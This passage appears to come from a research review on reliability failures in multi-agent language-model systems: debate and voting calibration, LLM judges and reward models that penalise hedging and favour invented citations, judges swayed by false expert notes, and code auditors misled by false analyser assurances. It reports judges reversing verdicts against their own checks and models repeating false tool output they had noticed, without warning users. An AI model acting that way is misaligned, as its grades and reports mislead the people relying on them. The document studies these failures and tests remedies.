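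The share of agents giving the leading answer was too low as an estimate of confidence on school mathematics problems that agents solved without communicating. For example, if six of ten agents agree and the other four give four different answers, the leading answer may deserve more than 60% confidence. When agents answered questions about common misconceptions in a chain, the share was too high because they had converged on the same wrong answers.

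Average accuracy can hide how many answers change when agents communicate. In that chain, 32% of the agents that had been right on their own became wrong, and 9% of those that had been wrong became right. Accuracy still rose by 0.6 points because only about 22% of the separate answers had been right, so the 9% applied to a much larger group.

Averaged over the benchmarks, the vote share was more reliable after debate than when agents answered separately, but less reliable after chains. Calibration error was 14.6% for debate, 18.0% for separate answers and 19.5% for chains, though the differences between benchmarks were larger than those between these averages. Even when agents answered separately, two with different models and prompts had a correlation of about 0.35 in whether they answered correctly. Chains raised this correlation by about 0.18, and debate raised it by about 0.12.

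Batra and colleagues converted such correlations into a number of "effective voters". For three agents whose correctness has a correlation of ρ, the formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}.$$

The three agents count as three voters if their correlation is zero, and as a single voter if it is one, since they are then always right or wrong together. The researchers measured this on questions where the agents had initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, the agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.90. Agents that reconsidered their answers for twelve rounds without seeing one another's answers counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters.

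By then, 94% to 99% of the initially divided debating groups had become unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups without communication. In shorter, three-round debates, the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than without communication. A rule that accepts unanimous answers and sends split votes to a person would therefore accept more errors after a debate.

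Recalibrating the vote share on questions with known answers can correct its average level, as in the two-agent study. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the best simple correction reduced calibration error from 18.0% to 7.0% but did not improve the AUROC of about 0.73. A trained program that also compared each group with the same agents run without communication reached an error of 5.6% and an AUROC of 0.84, but it requires labelled training data and that extra run.

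### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Even when components don't repeat or persuade one another, they can also produce probabilities that are impossible in combination. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of one component that puts a Republican's chance of winning at 60% and another that puts a Democrat's chance of winning the same election at 60%. Each number is possible on its own, but the two add up to 120%, even though only one candidate can win.

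In a larger example, four specialist agents were each given a different sector and estimated the chance that the largest public offering by a US artificial intelligence start-up in 2026 would come from it. The sectors were infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else, so exactly one had to be correct. No specialist knew that the others were estimating the alternatives, and their probabilities added up to 250%. A system that treated these probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if their sector is correct would spend $2.50 on all four, get $1 back and lose $1.50 whatever happened.

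Kotawala tested four models on 1,876 groups of logically related questions and found violations in 33% to 94% of them. The problem persisted in stronger models. The workshop version of *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* reports violations in 97.8% of 268 bets made with a panel of frontier models.

Kotawala tried to get models to fix the problem by giving the specialists retrieved information, telling them about the competing outcomes, or asking another model to reconcile the numbers. Each remedy failed or made matters worse in some cases. Arithmetic works better. A program can move the probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the rules. For the two parties, it subtracts 10 percentage points from each and gets 50% and 50%. For the four sectors, it subtracts about 37.5 points from each.

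The repair makes the numbers consistent but not necessarily accurate, and it works only if someone has told the program how the questions are related. Its practical value also depends on how the receiver uses the numbers. In simulated bets on 1,770 questions with known outcomes, the repair clearly helped a bettor who used the numbers as given, but gave almost no benefit to one who corrected them first.

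### When debate improves on a vote

A majority vote among separate answers takes less computation than a debate and is often just as accurate. Batra and colleagues found that debate beat an initial vote by only about one percentage point on two of their models, and the smaller gain on the third was inconclusive.

Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in 2025 for why debate may not make agents more accurate on average. In their simplified model, identical agents give every peer's answer equal weight. If each agent has a 60% chance of being right, the answers it reads are also right 60% of the time on average, so reading them leaves its expected chance at 60%, though its chance can rise or fall in any single debate.

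Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, proved that confidence can change this result if more confident answers are more likely to be right. Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and agents give right answers an average weight of 8 and wrong ones an average weight of 5. The right answers then have

$$\frac{0.6\times 8}{0.6\times 8+0.4\times 5}\approx 71\%$$

of the total weight, and the group tends to move towards them. The gain depends on the difference in confidence. GPT-4o's averages of 99.45 on right answers and 97.20 on wrong ones, reported earlier, would raise the weight of the right answers only from 75% to about 75.4%.

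Models rarely state such useful confidence by themselves, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state it and to take their peers' confidence into account. Five copies of a model then debated for five rounds. The training did not include the last two tests in the table.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Plain debate | Debate with trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, school mathematics | 90.8% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
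| Qwen-2.5-7B, general knowledge | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, graduate-level science | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, school science | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 87.0% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 71.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, graduate-level science | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 83.2% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

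Some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the confidence scores. To check, the researchers trained other copies to combine answers without rewarding accurate confidence. When both kinds of debate started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the version that used confidence scores did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, mostly by less than two points. The main results do not include a plain vote among the trained models, which would show how much the debate itself contributed.

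An older experiment suggests that the quality of the confidence signal matters a great deal. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, gave debating copies of Mistral-7B a measure of each agent's uncertainty based on token probabilities. Average accuracy was 53% without the measure and at most 55% with it. The researchers then used a perfect signal, which marked every answer as right or wrong. Accuracy reached only 57% when they wrote this signal into the prompt, so even perfect confidence helped little when the receiving model had to interpret it from text. Accuracy reached 67% when they used the signal to change how much attention the model paid to each agent's words.

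The effect of debate also depends on the task. In the study by Elahi and colleagues, plain debate's accuracy score was 3 to 8 points lower than the better single agent's on four of the five benchmarks, but 4 points higher on college-level questions. They suggest that debate works better when a question has one verifiable answer than when the labels are open to interpretation.

Giving a group of agents new evidence can help more than adding more agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared debates on the same questions while changing one feature at a time. On questions that require several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and groups of seven more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

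## Models that grade other models' answers

Several models can settle on an answer by voting or debating, but many developers have another model choose. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. It receives a question and one or more answers, sometimes with a reference answer to check them against. It then marks an answer right or wrong, scores it, or picks the better of two.

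A pipeline may generate ten answers and pass on only the one a grader scores highest. A company may rank competing systems by their scores and buy the top one. Training on human preferences, described earlier, also relies on a grader, the reward model, which predicts people's choices. If graders mark down hedged answers, pipelines filter them out, rankings favour systems that don't hedge, and training discourages hedging. Right-or-wrong scoring adds to this pressure because it gives no credit for admitting doubt.

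### Marks lost for a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called EMBER. Its main part contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. People had marked each answer right or wrong. Without changing the underlying answer, the researchers used GPT-4o to make two more versions of each, one with an expression of certainty such as "I am confident" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". Five LLM judges then graded every version against a reference answer. The table shows how often three of the judges accepted GPT-4's 844 right answers.

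| Judge | Plain | With an expression of certainty | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedges also made these judges reject more wrong answers, so the judges became harsher overall. Across right and wrong answers, Llama-3-8B accepted about 88% of GPT-4's plain answers and 42% of the same answers with hedges. A company using this judge to compare two equally accurate systems could conclude that the hedging one was half as good.

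Like the other judges, GPT-4-turbo appears to have accepted fewer of GPT-4's right answers when they contained hedges (88.5%, down from 91.7%). Lee and colleagues describe it as an exception that accepted more, but their separate results for the two sets of questions indicate that the figures for right and wrong answers are swapped in the main table.

The hedges hardly changed human graders' accuracy, which was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Counting right and wrong answers together, as these figures do, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 54%, while Llama-3-70B's fell only from 91% to 89%. The human test used just 100 answers, with three people grading each version, so it can't show that people were less affected than Llama-3-70B. It does suggest that the hedges left the meaning of most answers intact, which needed checking because they included "seems unlikely" and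 "I don't know".

Llama-3-70B was much less reliable without a reference answer. When it compared plain answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. Some of that drop could be reasonable, because a reader might prefer the plainer of two right answers. But the judge also did worse on pairs with exactly one right answer, choosing correctly 88.5% of the time when both answers were plain and 72.0% when only the right one was hedged.

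### The same penalty in training

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for this penalty in five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and compared the scores. A good grader would score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

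All five reward models preferred wrong answers without a hedge to wrong answers with one. Their accuracy in choosing a right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained the hedge.

The researchers then calculated the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and plain answers, and removed that component. Afterwards, each reward model tended to score the plain version higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and the hedged version higher where it could not. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The reward models therefore had some of the information they needed to reward justified hedges, but a general bias against hedging had kept it from showing in their scores.

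Fein and colleagues did not test whether models trained with these graders hedge less, but there is some indirect evidence that they do. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores, the same order as in EMBER. In that work, language models rarely hedged and favoured expressions of certainty when they expressed confidence at all. This tendency was weaker in models without preference training, which fits the idea that training with reward models reduces hedging, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

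### Confident tone and invented citations

Newer judge models are fairly resistant to a confident tone but still vulnerable to citations. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judges pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. They used the model Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite the answers to favour the wrong one. In 500 pairs, the wrong answer became assertive ("It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously") and the right answer hesitant. In another 500, the wrong answer gained invented citations, institutions and academic jargon. The researchers also tested two remedies, a warning before the verdict and self-criticism after it.

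| Judge | Advantage given to the wrong answer | No remedy | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Assertive tone | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assertive tone | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Assertive tone | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented citation | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Invented citation | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
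| Gemma 4 26B | Invented citation | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The percentages show how often the judge chose the right answer. A coin toss would score 50%, so Gemma 4 was barely better than chance when the wrong answer had a citation.

Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the original, unembellished pairs, so we can't tell exactly how many errors the rewriting caused. The missing baseline matters little for tone, because Opus made errors on only 1% of the pairs and each of the other two judges on about 8%, and tone can't have caused more errors than that. For citations, the upper limits are much higher, at 21% for Opus, 29% for gpt-oss and 49% for Gemma. Some of those errors may come from hard questions, but both tests drew on the same collection of questions, and the tone results suggest that the judges knew most of the answers. The citations therefore probably caused a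 large share of the errors.

The citation and tone tests also overlap. The main text describes the right answers in the citation test as unembellished, but according to the appendix, the researchers also made right answers casual or hesitant. One correctly denies that the MMR vaccine is linked to autism, but adds "not totally sure though". The citation test may therefore measure the combined effect of a citation in one answer and hesitation in the other. In the tone test, the appendix's example of a hesitant right answer contains no hedge. If many pairs were like that one, the test is weaker evidence of whether judges still penalise doubt.

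Progress since EMBER may be smaller than a comparison with Llama-3-8B suggests. In EMBER's pairwise test, GPT-4o chose a hedged right answer over an assertive wrong one 90.3% of the time, already close to the newer results for gpt-oss and Gemma. Tone may also matter more when a judge lacks the information to tell which answer is right. For example, a judge comparing two renewal dates without the contract has little besides tone to base its choice on.

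Other signs of authority also influence judge models. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that they favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, an ordinary person, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the label, so a developer reading them would probably not notice its influence.

### Warning a judge or asking it to reconsider

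Yin and colleagues tested a warning to the judge that people tend to favour answers with academic sources, that citations may be fake, and that an answer can be right even if it sounds unsure. In self-criticism, the judge receives its first verdict, analyses whether the same tendency influenced it, and uses that analysis to decide again.

Self-criticism did at least as well as the warning for two of the three judges in the tone test, but the warning did better for all three in the citation test. Without a remedy, Opus made 106 errors in the citation test. The warning corrected 62 of them and, judging by the overall score, introduced about three new ones. Self-criticism corrected 28 and introduced none.

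The likely reason is that the critic has to decide whether the earlier verdict was biased, not whether it was right. In one pair, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* had confirmed. The judge chose the answer that said Wakefield had documented a link with vaccination. When the model criticised this verdict, it recognised that the paper was fraudulent but still found no bias, on the grounds that the chosen answer addressed the question more directly. The critic's instructions also told it to report bias only on clear evidence and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. The warning, by contrast, applies before the judge has a verdict to defend, and it tells the judge to ignore the citation altogether.

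The test also favours the warning, because the wrong answer is the one with the invented citation in every pair. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% but would be useless for grading a well-sourced report. A fairer test would include right answers with genuine citations.

An experiment on models answering questions suggests that excessive distrust is a risk. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented ones or none. When a false claim had an invented citation, three models made fewer errors than with no citation, perhaps because the citation prompted closer scrutiny. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate fell by 6.5 percentage points. But when a true claim had an invented citation, all seven models made more errors, by 3 to 22 points. Even real citations increased errors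 on true claims for six models. A small model judge, Qwen3-8B, graded the responses, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers on a sample of 1,500.

Asking a judge to reason before it decides is also an unreliable remedy. Lee and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-70B. When the judge compared two answers and only the right one was hedged, reasoning raised its accuracy from 72.0% to 87.1%. But when it graded single answers against a reference, reasoning lowered its acceptance of hedged right answers from 91.8% to 80.0%. They separately tested a one-sentence warning that expressions of confidence might be deceptive, which produced small changes in the same directions, to 74.1% and 89.3%.

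In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that some kinds of structured reasoning can make judges favour assertive text more. They gave five small open judges two summaries with the same content, one written more assertively. When the prompt only asked for a verdict, verdicts shifted towards the assertive summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift grew to 8 to 14 points. The researchers suggest that an assertive tone earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency.

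Separating the collection of evidence from the scoring nearly removed the effect, leaving a shift of at most 2 points. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and was not allowed to give a verdict. It then scored the summaries using only those notes. In a related test, the judge called 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs ties with this procedure, but almost never did with the simple prompt. Ties are correct for equivalent summaries, but a judge that usually answers "tie" also has few verdicts to shift. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge using this procedure can still pick the better of two summaries that differ in quality, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

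### When the judge can inspect the evidence

Some judges can run tests, query databases and open files before they decide, so in principle they don't need to rely on tone or reputation. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether these checks protect judges from a false claim about the work they are grading.

Four judges assessed about 980 records of agents working on tasks such as repairing software, moving files and checking claims on the web. Each judge had the full record and tools for checking the result. The researchers first took the majority of three verdicts, then repeated the process with a note contradicting that majority. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently concluded that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet. Separate checks supplied with the tasks established whether the agent had succeeded.

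| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Accuracy with false notes on all correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |

Opus was the most accurate judge until the notes were added, when it became the least accurate. Sonnet's advantage is partly due to the choice of tasks. Sonnet had produced the work in two of the five sets, including the largest, and may have been biased in favor of that work. On the other three sets, false notes overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

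A judge model is sometimes right to change its verdict after an expert disagrees. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and an independent expert who is right 90% of the time (9 to 1) reaches the opposite conclusion. If the judge has no other evidence, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the expert. But in many of these cases, the judge had stronger evidence for its verdict than its usual accuracy.

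In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the records, checked several of them and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it made the same checks and again found that the copying had succeeded, but it marked the work as failed with 70% confidence, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A program that received only the verdict would have no sign that it contradicted the judge's own checks.

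This pattern, in which the judge finds the right answer and then gives the opposite verdict, accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. The two open models more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to agree with the note. A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, sorted the reversals into these categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Both Claude judges also reversed more correct verdicts in runs where they took more steps. The correlations were weak, at just over 0.2, and harder cases may have both required more steps and produced verdicts that were easier to overturn. Still, the result gives little reason to expect telling a judge to investigate longer would solve the problem.

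### How confident the note sounds

Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording and claimed source. In this experiment, Sonnet marked which kinds of error had occurred in failed tasks, alongside a note saying that all of them had. The researchers measured how many of the originally unmarked errors Sonnet now marked.

| Wording, attributed to an automated checker | Share of remaining errors added |
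|---|---|
| "definitely" | 62% |
| "likely" | 41% |
| "appearing to" | 35% |
| "possibly" | 22% |

The judge therefore responded to hedges, and the note influenced it nearly three times as much with "definitely" as with "possibly". An upstream relay that changes a reviewer's "possibly" to "definitely" can greatly increase the reviewer's influence on the verdict without adding evidence. The claimed source mattered too. Without a word such as "definitely" or "possibly", a note attributed to a domain expert had an effect of 80%, compared with 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier model judge.

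Even a very weak note had some effect on verdicts about whether a task had succeeded. When the writer said they had "only skimmed" the work and thought it might be incomplete, 8% of correct verdicts changed, compared with 26% for the confident expert. Some of the 8% may be ordinary variation between runs, since taking the majority of three verdicts reduces that variation but does not eliminate it.

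The most effective of the four remedies was adding a line to the prompt to warn the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and instruct it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. In tests on Sonnet, false notes then overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. But true notes also corrected fewer wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it might work less well against an unexpected one.

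Whether the line improves accuracy depends on how often the notes are right. Let *w* be the share of contradicted verdicts that are wrong. The notes change accuracy on those verdicts by

$$0.30w-0.18(1-w)$$

without the line and by

$$0.12w-0.05(1-w)$$

with it. The second result is higher when *w* is below about 42%. If Sonnet's rates held elsewhere, a developer whose reviewers were right in more than 42% of their disagreements with the judge would get more accurate verdicts by leaving the line out.

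## Code auditors given false reports from an analysis tool

A false note from a supposed expert can overturn a judge model's correct verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Many pipelines also give models reports from conventional software, which contain specific claims that a model could check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people often follow automated aids too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models do the same when they search code for security flaws with help from a static analyser.

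A static analyser is a program that examines source code without running it. It can report that a safety check is missing or that one is in place, and either report can be wrong.

### True and false notes about the same line

This invented function, written in the language C, returns the price at position `i` in a list:

```c
1  int get_price(int *prices, int count, int i) {
2      if (i >= count) return -1;
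3      return prices[i];
4  }
```

Line 2 rejects positions past the end of the list but accepts negative ones. If `i` is −5, the function reads whatever happens to be in memory before the list, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The repaired version has `if (i < 0 || i >= count) return -1;` on line 2. An analyser could attach these notes to line 3:

| Version | True note | False note |
|---|---|---|
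| Flawed | Nothing here stops `i` from being negative | Line 2 checks that `i` is not negative |
| Repaired | Line 2 checks that `i` is not negative | Nothing here stops `i` from being negative |

The note on the flawed version is a false assurance, and the note on the repaired version is a false alarm. Anyone can refute either note by reading line 2.

Liu and Gao wrote an analyser that produces such notes and ran it on PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ functions before and after a security repair. They used 916 pairs of functions and eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. In each of 16,572 audits, a model read one function and ended with a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe". The six conditions differed only in the notes:

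- no notes
- every true note
- true notes about the operations that the repair affected
- true notes about other operations
- a false assurance, on flawed functions
- a false alarm, on repaired functions

Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operation in the same function. Both direct the model to the same place, so a consistent difference in verdicts must come from the notes' content. Comparing a false note with no note would have mixed the effect of pointing the model to a line with the effect of misinforming it about that line.

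### Assurances mislead more than alarms

Providing all of the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two DeepSeek configurations tested, and the confidence intervals included zero. The models may not have needed the information. In a preliminary test on Python programs, one of the DeepSeek models made 337 claims about program structure, and all were correct.

False notes had different effects depending on their direction. The table shows the four configurations that Liu and Gao tested first.

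| Model | Flaws found, true notes | Flaws found, false assurance | Repaired code cleared, true notes | Repaired code cleared, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning on | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning on | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with them. False alarms made it more accurate. It typically went to the flagged line, found the check that had been reported missing, and cleared the function. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is based on only 29 functions and is not statistically significant.

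The 11-point drop for deepseek-chat probably overstates the effect of the false assurance. On a flawed function, the true note is a correct warning, so replacing it with a false assurance also removes a useful clue. True notes about the repaired operations raised this model's detection of flaws by about 6 points compared with no notes, so perhaps half the drop comes from losing the warning, although both figures are uncertain.

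Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a model trusts the notes. Qwen-plus called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes said, so a false alarm had little room to push it further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, again compared with true notes:

$$A = \bigl[P(\text{safe}\mid\text{false assurance})-P(\text{safe}\mid\text{true notes})\bigr]-\bigl[P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{false alarm})-P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{true notes})\bigr].$$

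The first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers repaired ones. If notes only made a model more or less willing to report flaws, the two brackets would be about equal and the asymmetry *A* would be near zero.

Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the first results, then fixed their hypothesis and analysis before testing seven new models. False assurances moved the new models' verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven models. False assurances significantly reduced flaw detection in four of the new models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

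### Whether models can check an assurance

The models' written answers suggest that they often don't look for evidence against an assurance. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. It tended to restate an assurance as a fact and move on to other parts of the function. False assurances did not mislead Qwen-plus in this set of functions, and it disputed them slightly more often than false alarms.

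Assurances might also be harder to refute, because showing that a check is absent can take more work than finding one. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same claims in a separate call and asked only whether the code supported them.

| Claim | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True warning | 45% |

When asked, the model rejected false assurances nearly as often as false alarms, so most of the difference in the audits seems to come from whether it checks them. False assurances were still somewhat harder to refute. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the repaired functions and 36 of the flawed ones.

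The last row also complicates the idea that models scrutinise alarms and trust assurances, because deepseek-chat rejected nearly half of the true warnings. Part of its resistance to false alarms may be a general distrust of warnings. Suppose an analyser produces 100 assurances and 100 warnings, and 10 of each are false. At these rates, a separate check would reject about 8 false assurances and 2 true ones, but about 8 false warnings and 40 true ones. A developer could reasonably use such a check to filter assurances, but using it to filter warnings would discard many real problems.

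### Remedies that failed and one that partly worked

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how each changed the detection of flaws under false assurances. All results except the last are for deepseek-chat.

| Change | Functions | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Original set | +11 points, not significant |
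| Remove all assurances | Original set | No effect |
| Print each line that a note cites beside the note | Original set | No effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Original set | +18 points |
| The same rewording | New set | +8 points, not significant |
| Audit without notes first, then reconsider with them | Development set | +5 points |
| Check notes in a separate call and withhold rejected ones | Development set | +6 points |
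| Check notes in a separate call and list rejected ones as contradicted | Development set | +13 points |
| Audit first, then reconsider with the checked notes and the list | Development set | +6 points |
| Separate check with the list of rejected notes | 300 new pairs | +12 points (*p* = 0.002) |
| Separate check with the list, qwen-plus | 300 new pairs | +6 points, not significant |

Rewording the assurances no longer looked like the best remedy when the researchers tried it on new functions. They had picked it from four options using the same functions on which they measured its benefit, which tends to favour an option that did well by chance. They then developed more remedies on separate data, chose one, and tested it once on 300 unseen pairs.

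Printing the cited line beside each note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false assurance. For the example function, the note "Line 2 checks that `i` is not negative" would have appeared next to a line that plainly checks something else. Removing assurances altogether reduced detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

The separate check raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 54% to 66% and did not change its accuracy with true notes. False assurances had lowered detection by only about 6 points on these functions, so detection ended up above the level reached with true notes. This is probably because every false assurance in the experiment concerned the check missing from the function, so the auditor could also use the list of contradicted notes to locate the flaw. That would explain why listing the rejected notes helped more than withholding them. The gain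 could be smaller in a pipeline where wrong assurances are scattered among harmless operations.

Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant. Its resistance to false assurances did not hold on the 300 new pairs, where false assurances reduced its detection from 89% to 78%. Testing a model on a single set of functions can therefore make it look safer than it is.

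### Beyond short C and C++ functions

Most of the functions had at most 150 lines, and the model saw each one in isolation. The false notes were designed to be easy to refute. A real analyser may wrongly report that a value is safe because of code in another file, which the auditor cannot see. Liu and Gao expect models to defer even more to errors that are harder to refute. None of their auditors were models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most ran with reasoning switched off.

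The pattern differs when the tool reports only a verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". On PrimeVul, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 points more of the flawed functions after "VULNERABLE" than after "SAFE", but it also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the repaired ones. For GPT 5.2, both rates were about 10 points lower after "VULNERABLE". The study also varied the code author's reputation and the wording of the task. Across all models and types of context, correct detections and false positives rose or fell together by almost the same amount.

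A false alarm can therefore do harm when it gives only a verdict. This may be because "VULNERABLE" doesn't direct the model to a line it can inspect, as a specific alarm does, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Verdicts also influenced Sonnet's detection of flaws outside C and C++, with differences of 19 points in Java and 16 in Python.

### False search results and other tool output

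Earlier research had found that models often prefer a false document to their own correct answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, with and without a document containing an altered answer. When their own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Models were less likely to adopt a false answer when it was far from the truth or when they had given their own answer a high token probability. In one example, GPT-4o accepted a maximum drug dose of 45 mg in place of the true 30 mg, but rejected 300 mg.

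In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents that call tools themselves. They altered the output of a web search, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a program that runs calculations. The averages below are for plausible errors across 14 models.

| Tool | False output adopted | Adopted when the model was right without the tool |
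|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68% | 56% |
| Sub-agent | 40% | 27% |
| Calculation | 36% | 34% |

Newer models had the same problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false search results. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted 33% to 40% of them.

A model can detect the error and still repeat it in its answer. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of cases and the correct value in at least 64%. Yet across the 14 models, 4% of the final answers that adopted false search results or calculations included a warning to the user.

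Whether a model accepts a result can depend more on the result's source than on its content. In one test, six models adopted 40% of false calculations that came from a tool but only 2% of the same results when a user supplied them, although the set-ups also differed in whether the model could call tools.

Yang and colleagues also attached reliability scores to false search results and told the models to take the scores into account. The models adopted 72% of results with a score of 0.10 and 74% of those with a score of 0.95. Using the words "Low" and "High" made slightly more difference, with adoption at 70% and 75%. An upstream component could therefore attach an accurate low score to its output and barely change how often the receiver adopts it. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut adoption from 40% to 30% for calculations, but only from 75% to 70%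 for searches.

An agent may also fail to request an available warning signal. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B a trained program that classifies research papers. The agent could request a label and, separately, a score designed to flag labels that were probably wrong. In 83% of cases, it made a single call and read only the label. Its final answers matched the program's labels at least 97% of the time.

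### Getting the result of a check into the decision

These results support separating the check from the main task, but the result of the check must also reach the model that decides. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve open models logic puzzles with a wrong solution attached. When a separate call asked whether the solution was valid, eleven models rejected it at least 90% of the time. When the models were asked to solve the puzzle with the same solution offered as a suggestion, all twelve adopted it at least 93% of the time. The rejection rate overstates how well the models can check solutions, because every solution was wrong and a model could score 100% by always answering "invalid". But eleven models did better than chance in a more detailed test on individual parts of the puzzles, which included both right and wrong cases.

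The models solving the puzzles did not see the verdicts from the separate checks, but the auditor in the code experiment saw an explicit list of rejected notes.

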